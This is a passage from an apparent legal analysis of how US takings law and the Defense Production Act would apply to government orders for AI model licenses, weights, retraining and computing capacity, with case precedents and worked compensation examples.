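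A developer would do better to argue that the restriction affects the price. An unrestricted license gives the buyer more than a restricted one, so it may have a higher market value. Suppose a restricted license sells for $100 million a year and a willing seller would charge $110 million for an unrestricted one. A developer forced to grant the unrestricted license for $100 million would lose $10 million a year, which it could recover if a court treated the forced license as a taking.

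Proving the higher price would be difficult. The best evidence is what other developers charge, and Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. If they charge no more for unrestricted use, the market value of the restriction is close to zero. The comparison is less useful if their contracts also limit use. OpenAI announced a classified contract with three "red lines" the day after Anthropic's designation, but Endrias and Rozenshtein report some debate over whether its terms are any stricter than "all lawful use."

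Anthropic's reasons for the restrictions also have little to do with price. It told the Pentagon that giving up the restrictions would contradict its founders' purpose in starting the company. Fair market value leaves out such reasons, just as it left out the pepper owner's wish to wait for a better price, so a developer could have no right to payment for what it cared about most in the dispute. A developer might also lose customers or employees who object to the military's use of its model, but a court would probably treat those as consequential losses and not require payment for them.

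### A copy of the weights

Officials might want the weights on their own machines so that a developer can't cut off access, or so that they can use the model on a secret network. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic provides its models to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and can't reach them afterward, so part of this demand wouldn't be new to the company. A developer that already provides its models this way would struggle to argue that it doesn't supply the item, but the argument is much stronger for one that runs its model only on servers it controls.

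The terms of access matter as much as the location. An agency can run a model under a license that doesn't let it copy the weights, modify them, or keep them after the license ends. An order for permanent and unrestricted possession would give the government far more than such a license does.

The Act defines "materials" to include products and certain technical information, and model weights fit the word "products" reasonably well. The developer would respond that an order to hand over property permanently is a requisition, and that Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953. This response is strong against a demand for permanent possession but weaker against an order to license one copy for a year at a stated price, which looks more like an ordinary software purchase.

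If the order is lawful, the developer has a better takings claim than under any of the other demands. The government would be acquiring something valuable for its own use from an owner that had no right to refuse. The government could argue, as it could if it demanded a model for testing, that the developer still has its own copy. But that argument is less persuasive when the military uses its copy for work that it would otherwise have paid the developer to do.

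### What a license would cost

Developers rarely sell the weights of their best models, so a court would have to work out what price a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on. One starting point is the profit the developer loses when the government runs its own copy of the model instead of buying the developer's service. Suppose an agency would have spent $60 million a year on the service, and providing it would have cost the developer $25 million in computing and other expenses. If the government runs the copy on its own machines, it bears those expenses, so the developer loses $35 million a year. That is a reasonable first estimate of the annual license fee.

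That estimate requires a record of how much the agency used the model. If the developer, like Anthropic, couldn't see activity on military systems, it would have to rely on the government's count, some of which might be classified. A fee based on the number of users or machines would be less exact but easier to check.

A willing seller would also charge for the risk of theft. If a government copy adds a 1 percent chance of a leak that would cost the developer $5 billion, the developer would want another $50 million. A court shouldn't dismiss this amount as a consequential loss, because the seller would know about the risk and include it in the price. The government could dispute both the chance of a leak and the size of the loss, though, and it might protect the weights better than the developer does.

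The cost of training a model is a poor guide to what the government should pay for it, as the copper dealer's costs were in *Vogelstein*. A model may have cost $2 billion to train, but the developer can still sell access to everyone else after the government gets its copy.

Anthropic's $200 million agreement isn't much better evidence, because that figure was a maximum and the agreement covered help with integrating AI across the department as well as the model itself. Weights that a developer publishes for free are comparable only if their model can do the same work.

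A permanent copy may be worth only a little more than a short license. If a better model makes the copy obsolete after 18 months, the developer loses $52.5 million, at $35 million a year, plus whatever it would charge for the risk of theft. The government might pay more for permanent possession if it feared losing access to later models, but compensation depends on the market price, not on how badly the government needs the property.

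### An order to retrain

A retraining order would make the developer produce a model that behaves differently, such as one that no longer refuses certain military requests. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an existing model sold on different terms does. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one, which supports this view.

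The Act's definition of "services" includes developing a "critical technology item," which gives the government a textual argument. The government could also cite the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on the Sable pipeline, in which the office interpreted the allocation power as covering the effort needed to produce something.

The government could also cite Amodei's written statement that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models to national security customers. Its lawyers could compare Anthropic to a manufacturer that designs circuit boards to its customers' specifications and therefore can't object that an order calls for a new design. That is a good reply to a claim that Anthropic never tailors its models, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a company can do custom work without offering to build whatever a customer wants.

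The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their own jurisdiction. In one case, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, finding that the government was asking for authority that "Congress chose not to confer." Rozenshtein points out that the government would be in a stronger position under the DPA, which expressly authorizes compulsion. Even so, Baker's objection about products that a company doesn't ordinarily supply is strongest here. A developer would probably have the better statutory argument, and might never need to ask for compensation.

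### Forced work and the duty to pay

If a court upheld a retraining order, the developer would have trouble showing what property the government took. A retraining order mainly uses the time of engineers and machines, whereas an order for circuit boards takes goods that the company owns or will own. The company pays for its engineers' labor but doesn't own it, and a duty to spend money usually isn't a taking.

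*Hurtado*, the case about jailed witnesses, is the Supreme Court's main decision on compelled service without full pay. The witnesses lost their constitutional takings claim, but the Court read the witness-fee statute to entitle them to $20, instead of $1, for each day they spent in jail once the trial had begun.

Courts have divided over whether ordering lawyers to represent poor clients for little or no pay is a taking. In *United States v. Dillon* (1965), the Ninth Circuit found no taking, reasoning that lawyers have traditionally owed this service and accept the duty when they join the profession. In *Family Division Trial Lawyers v. Moultrie* (1984), the D.C. Circuit left open the possibility that an unreasonable amount of unpaid work could be a taking.

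Some state courts have gone further. In *DeLisio v. Alaska Superior Court* (1987), a lawyer refused to defend a criminal case without adequate pay. The Alaska Supreme Court held that labor is property under the state constitution, and that the state had to pay what an average competent lawyer would earn on the open market. The Kansas Supreme Court also recognized lawyers' services as property that year, in *State ex rel. Stephan v. Smith*.

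An AI developer can distinguish *Hurtado* and *Dillon* because it owes no comparable duty. Nearly everyone can be called to testify, and lawyers practice under a license, but developers need no license and have never had a general duty to build models for the government. The developer still has to show that the work was property. *DeLisio* offers limited support because it interpreted a state constitution and the lawyer sought payment for his own labor, not for the labor of employees.

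The developer should instead claim compensation for the finished model. In *Liggett & Myers*, the Supreme Court held that the government had taken tobacco even though the company hadn't yet made it when the Navy ordered it. By the same reasoning, the government takes the retrained model when the developer delivers it, and owes the model's market value.

That value might be less than the developer's costs. Suppose the developer spends $40 million on retraining and the government pays $25 million. If nobody else wants a model built for military use, the developer could lose $15 million and still be unable to show that the model was worth more than $25 million. A court might use the cost of producing the model in place of a market price, but the developer couldn't count on that.

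The Act also limits whose work officials can compel. Section 101(a) excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power, so officials can order a company to retrain a model but can't order a particular researcher to do it. The allocation clause covers "services" and doesn't repeat the exclusion, but it would be strange if officials could use it to assign people to jobs when Congress had excluded employment contracts from the priority power. An order that stopped researchers from quitting would also conflict with the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude.

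If the researchers who knew how to do the work resigned, the company could argue that its failure to fill the order wasn't willful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, which makes mass resignations more plausible. Justice Frankfurter saw the same problem when he doubted that the government could get skilled people to work well if it seized Bethlehem's shipyards.

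### Objections that payment doesn't answer

Paying full value for a model resolves only the takings objection. If Title I doesn't authorize an order for a new product, a generous price doesn't give the government that authority. Bullock suggested that a developer would probably comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. The developer should also reserve its claim for compensation in case the court upholds the order.

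Paying a developer doesn't resolve a free speech objection either. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't require a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, even though the customers would have paid. A developer could argue that its training decisions are also expression, and that a retraining order would force it to create a model that expresses values it rejects. Rozenshtein describes this question as unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court recognized that some decisions platforms make with algorithms are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

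The government would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressured universities to give military recruiters the same access to their law schools as other employers. The Court reasoned that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said. That reasoning applies well to an order for faster access to a model, and probably to one for a license to the weights, but it applies poorly to an order for retraining because the developer would have to create something new.

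The First Amendment prohibits officials from punishing a company for criticizing them, so a developer could challenge any of the four demands if officials made it for that reason. The two courts in Anthropic's cases disagreed about whether such retaliation had occurred. Axios reported in March that Representative Sam Liccardo of California planned an amendment to the DPA that would also bar agencies from retaliating against AI vendors.

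The appeals court's decision could also help the government defend a future DPA order. According to Defense News, the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Government lawyers could use that reasoning to argue that removing a developer's restrictions promotes the national defense.

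## Measuring compensation and bringing a claim

A developer that fails to block an order for its model may still have a claim for money, like a manufacturer that fills an unwelcome order for circuit boards. The amount depends on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), Justice Frankfurter illustrated why with the example of land for a firing range. Farmland and swamp might suit the army equally well, but the farmer loses more and should receive more.

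Compensation covers only value that a buyer would pay for. Justice Frankfurter excluded value that comes from an owner's "unique need for property or idiosyncratic attachment to it." Compensation also excludes most indirect losses, including the cost of moving a business after the government takes its building.

Courts normally base compensation on market value but don't have to. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), a Michigan county auctioned a family's home over $2,241.93 in unpaid property tax. The home sold for $76,008, although the county had assessed it at $194,400. The Court held that the family could recover only what was left of the auction price after the tax, as long as the sale was fair by historical standards. Government lawyers may quote its remark that what is just in one context may not be just in another. But the Court kept market value as the default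 for eminent domain. It also relied partly on the fact that owners can generally avoid a tax sale, whereas a company can't pay to avoid a rated order.

### Coal worth more than the official price

Officials tend to use the DPA when a product is scarce, and a scarce product can have several prices at once. The leading case on choosing among them is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New River Collieries Company* (1923). Between September 1919 and February 1921, the Navy requisitioned more than 60,000 tons of the company's coal at Hampton Roads, Virginia. The company rejected the price the president set. The government paid 75 percent of that price, and the company sued for the rest of what it thought the coal was worth.

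Foreign buyers at the port were paying considerably more than domestic ones, and New River exported nearly two-thirds of its output. The Court upheld a jury award based on the export price. The government had wanted the jury to consider what the coal cost to produce, what domestic buyers paid, and what customers paid under contracts for future delivery. The Court held that this evidence was irrelevant because the company could have sold the coal for export, for immediate delivery, when the Navy took it.

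The U.S. Supreme Court also held that only judges can decide what compensation is due, and that no other branch can "prescribe any binding rule in that regard." The DPAS price rule therefore limits what a supplier can charge, but it doesn't bind a court valuing taken property. If a company sells circuit boards for $400 under long-term contracts while they sell for $700 on a busy spot market, *New River* supports $700 for any board it could have sold on the spot market on the day of the taking. The company has a weaker case for $700 on boards it had already promised to other customers at $400.

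The government lost again in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Davis v. Newton Coal Co.* (1925). Newton, a Philadelphia company, had bought coal that was in transit by rail in January and February 1920. The director general of railroads, who was running the lines for the government, took 113 cars of it and burned the coal in locomotives. The mines received the price in Newton's purchase contracts, and the government said it owed nothing more. Officials had acted under fuel regulations and had not called this a taking, but Justice James McReynolds wrote that "the incantation pronounced at the time is not of controlling importance." The Court awarded Newton the difference between the contract price and the market value, about $1.44 a ton.

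Newton and Omnia had both bought at a good price, but Newton owned the coal in the railcars, while Omnia had only a contract for undelivered steel. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that owns a diverted shipment of AI chips could claim their market value even if it had paid less.

### Goods under a price ceiling

During the Second World War, price ceilings applied to ordinary buyers as well as the government, so an owner often couldn't point to a higher lawful price. *United States v. John J. Felin & Co., Inc.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1948) began with a federal food agency's priority order to a Philadelphia meat packer for 225,000 pounds of lard and pork. Felin refused to sell at the ceiling price because live hogs, which had no ceiling, had become too expensive. The government seized the goods in March 1943. Felin accepted the official price for the lard but rejected $25,112.50 for the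 pork, took half of that sum as partial payment, and sued. The Court of Claims found that replacing the pork would have cost $30,293.

The Supreme Court reversed that award by seven votes to two, but no majority agreed on the reason. Frankfurter, writing for three justices, thought Felin hadn't proved a loss. Packers turn hogs into many products, and accountants can't determine how much of a hog's price to assign to the ham. Felin would have had to show a loss across its whole business for the relevant period, but its net income for 1943 was $233,369, more than three times the previous year's.

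Justice Stanley Reed, also writing for three justices, thought the ceiling price was the only proper measure for perishable goods, because Felin couldn't lawfully have sold them for more. Justice Wiley Rutledge would have presumed the ceiling price was enough and let the owner prove otherwise. In dissent, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a price for voluntary sales can't measure what the government owes someone it forces to sell. Jackson's view fits best with the price-control cases, in which owners lost because they were free to keep their goods.

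In *Commodities Trading*, the black pepper case, the owner sought 22 cents a pound, or about $167,000, for about 760,000 pounds from its stock of 17 million. The Court of Claims awarded 15 cents a pound. The Supreme Court allowed only the ceiling price of 6.63 cents, or about $50,000, even though the Court of Claims had found that this pepper cost its owner 12.7 cents a pound.

Justice Hugo Black wrote that Congress had wanted governments, which were buying about half of the nation's output, to pay the same prices as other buyers. He reasoned that paying more to owners who held out for a requisition would reward "recalcitrance in time of war." An owner that proved a special hardship might receive more than the ceiling price, but having paid more than that price for the goods didn't count as a special hardship.

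A DPA supplier today should be able to distinguish both cases, because its other customers can still pay more, as foreign coal buyers did in *New River*. Reed also said the answer would be different if the government had fixed prices mainly to acquire the property.

The problem of proof that Frankfurter raised is a bigger risk. A cloud company's buildings, staff and network serve many customers at once, so working out the cost of one job would be almost as hard as working out the cost of one ham. The company should prove its claim with evidence of what other customers paid.

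### Temporary use and lost customers

When the government takes property temporarily, the usual measure of compensation is rent. In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball family's laundry in Omaha to wash clothes for its personnel. It kept most of the 180 employees and stayed until March 1946. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear.

The company wanted the difference between the property's value when the Army arrived and when the Army left. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this measure because a plant might not lose any value in that time, leaving the owner with nothing for years of use. The Court held that the proper amount was the rent the owner could probably have obtained.

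The justices split five to four over whether the government owed the laundry for its lost customers. Kimball had no other plant, so it had stopped serving the public, and it claimed that its customer lists were worthless by the time the Army left. Frankfurter's majority held that the government had to pay for any value the customer relationships would have had during the occupation. An owner whose plant the government buys outright can move the business, and courts don't award compensation for customers lost in the move. But Kimball was going to get its plant back, so it made little sense to build another while it waited. The majority sent the case back to the trial court and warned that the laundry would need solid evidence that a buyer would have paid for the relationships. Justice William O. Douglas argued in dissent that the Army had never used those relationships.

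One way to estimate the value of intangible assets, such as customer relationships and good management, is to compare the company's profit with a normal return on its physical assets. Suppose the government takes over a cloud company's only data center, which is worth $400 million and earns $60 million a year. If a normal return is 10 percent, or $40 million, the remaining $20 million may come from the intangible assets. Over 90 days, that is about $4.9 million.

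The company couldn't add all of this sum to a full commercial rental price, because the price would already include much of the same profit. A company with several data centers would also have trouble relying on *Kimball* if it could move its customers to another center.

### A hypothetical order for 90 days of computing

Suppose officials take exclusive use of 10,000 accelerators (AI chips) for 90 days, and a court treats this as a physical taking. The government would have taken 21.6 million accelerator-hours (10,000 × 90 × 24). The rates in this table are assumptions, not current market prices.

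| Measure | Rate per accelerator-hour | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public list price | $3.00 | $64.8 million |
| Long-term contract price | $2.00 | $43.2 million |
| Electricity alone | $0.15 | $3.24 million |

The owner would ask for the list price. It would cite *New River*, in which the price for immediate delivery prevailed over prices in contracts for future delivery. It could also cite *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), in which the Supreme Court considered a military taking of warehouse space that the carmaker was leasing. GM had to clear out its property within 11 days but remained responsible for the rest of its lease. The Court held that paying GM only the ordinary long-term rent wasn't enough. By the same reasoning, the government shouldn't get a three-year customer's discount for 90 days of use.

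A list price is only an asking price unless customers pay it. In *New River*, customers had bought about 36 million tons of coal on the open market. The owner of 10,000 accelerators will have trouble showing that it could have rented them all out at $3.00 if nobody rents that many at that price.

The government would offer the contract price, which has some support in *Felin*. The official award for the pork used the ceiling price for carload sales, which was $1,250 less than Felin could have charged for the same pork in small deliveries. Frankfurter accepted the lower figure partly because the packer had avoided the cost of billing and trucking. A cloud company similarly saves money when one customer takes 10,000 accelerators and leaves none idle. The $43.2 million figure is also more persuasive if the company had already committed the machines to other customers at $2.00.

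A court could well choose an amount between the two. If the company normally charges $3.00 an hour for each accelerator but rents out only 80 percent of the available hours, it would have earned $51.84 million over the 90 days. That seems a fair starting point for negotiating a price for the whole block.

The electricity figure is a cost, and under *New River* the owner's costs are irrelevant when there is a market price. The government's best authority for paying so little is *Alabama Power*, the case about utility poles, but it helps only if the accelerators would otherwise have sat idle. If the government pays the power bill itself, the court should subtract $3.24 million from a rental price that includes power, reducing it from $43.2 million to $39.96 million.

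An AI developer could claim the same rates for its own cluster, but probably not the sales it lost because a product was late. Suppose losing the accelerators delays a new model by 90 days and costs the developer $300 million in sales. Another company renting the machines would pay for computing time, not for this developer's chance to launch before a competitor. The lost sales are also hard to prove, because the model might have been late anyway or might have sold badly. In *Commodities Trading*, the Court rejected the pepper owner's claim partly because it depended on guesses about future prices.

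*Kimball* is unlikely to support a claim for sales lost from the launch, because the laundry in that case had to close an established business. The developer would be claiming sales of a product it hadn't released, and it might still be serving its existing customers.

The developer has a better claim for the cost of stopping and restarting the training run. In *General Motors*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed evidence of moving costs because a tenant would consider them when deciding what to charge for a short sublease. A developer asked to give up its accelerators in the middle of a run would also want a higher price. If restarting the run costs $4 million in engineering work, the developer could argue that a willing seller would have added that amount to the rent.

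### Contract claims and takings claims

A company that has accepted a government contract usually has to treat a price dispute as a contract claim. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, it submits a written claim to the contracting officer, who issues a decision. The company can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. It generally has to keep working in the meantime.

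The contract determines the outcome of such a claim. If the company agreed to $2.00 per accelerator-hour, evidence that others were paying $3.00 won't get it the extra dollar. A subcontractor usually can't use this process directly. A chip maker that received its rated order from a circuit board maker would have to ask the board maker to bring the claim on its behalf, or sue the board maker.

A company can bring a takings claim if it says it never agreed to the sale and the government took its property. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium* explains that the Court of Federal Claims first heard the landlords' case because they sought money from the federal government. A company generally has six years to file there, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The company doesn't need a contracting officer's decision first,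 but it has to prove that a taking occurred and what the property was worth. If the government has paid $43.2 million for the accelerators and the court values their use at $64.8 million, the company would receive another $21.6 million plus interest for the delay.

A company that isn't sure whether it has a contract can plead both claims in the alternative, as long as it has taken the contract claim to the contracting officer first.

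A company that also wants a court to block the order has to time its suits carefully. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1500, bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while the same company has another suit pending elsewhere on substantially the same facts. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court applied this bar even though the two suits asked for different remedies. A company that has already asked a district court for an injunction therefore can't safely sue for compensation until that suit ends, and it must still sue within the six years. Federal Circuit precedent also lets it file the compensation suit first.

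### When an unlawful order defeats the claim

The government owes compensation for a taking only if its officials had authority to act. According to Midpage's summary of *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held in *Hooe v. United States* (1910) that acts without congressional authority aren't acts of the government and don't create takings liability. A company that persuades a court that its DPA order was illegal may therefore give the government a defense against a takings claim.

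The most important recent decision on this rule is the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention temporarily stopped landlords nationwide from evicting tenants. The Supreme Court later found that the agency had exceeded its powers. When landlords sued for compensation, the government argued that an unauthorized order couldn't be a taking, and the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case.

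In August 2024 the Federal Circuit revived the suit, two to one. According to the National Apartment Association's summary, the order was unauthorized, but the CDC had issued it within the normal scope of its duties. The majority also found that the agency hadn't violated an explicit prohibition from Congress. Officials' actions can therefore count as authorized for takings purposes even if the officials misread the statute they relied on.

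The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* in June 2025. A concurring opinion predicted that the question of what counts as authorized action "will continue to linger" until the Supreme Court settles it.

Under *Darby*, a company could probably still seek compensation if Commerce used its ordinary DPA process but misjudged how far Title I reaches, as it might by ordering the company to retrain an AI model. A procedural mistake, such as a gap in the paperwork behind a rated order, is even less likely to defeat the claim. The owners of the Craig coal unit could also use *Darby* by arguing that the energy secretary had the power to issue emergency orders but interpreted "emergency" too broadly.

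The claim is more likely to fail if officials did something that Congress expressly prohibited. Suppose Commerce orders a company to sell boards for $300 when their market price is $400, and the company argues that this violates the DPA's ban on price controls. If the court agrees, the government can reply that an order Congress prohibited can't be a taking. The company's best answer is that Congress prohibited only setting the price, and that officials still had authority to order delivery of the boards. That seems right, but no court appears to have decided the point under the DPA.

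In the Court of Federal Claims, the company should therefore plead that officials acted under Title I and within their normal duties. It should accept, for that case only, that the order was valid, and bring any challenge to it in another court. If the order turns out to be unauthorized after the government has kept and used the boards, the company might still recover their value under an implied contract. The Federal Circuit allowed a similar recovery in *United States v. Amdahl Corp.* (1986) for goods delivered under an invalid contract.

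### Filling the order under protest

The safest course for most companies is to fill the order and dispute the price in writing. A company that refuses risks prosecution, and if it delivers nothing, it may have no taking on which to base a claim. Felin could refuse its priority order and sue after the government seized the pork, but the DPA no longer lets the government requisition goods.

The company should send its protest before it delivers, so that its silence doesn't look like agreement to the price. It should also reserve both its contract and takings claims. If it doubts that the order is legal, it can reserve that challenge separately without declaring the order unauthorized.

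A protest doesn't prove that the price was too low, and in *Vogelstein* it didn't affect the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. The company should therefore keep dated quotes, recent invoices and a record of the customers it turned away. For computing capacity, it should also log how many accelerators the government used and for how long.

The company also needs to check the closing paperwork for a release of claims. Contractors often sign one when they receive final payment, and a general release could end the dispute unless the company lists its compensation claim as an exception.
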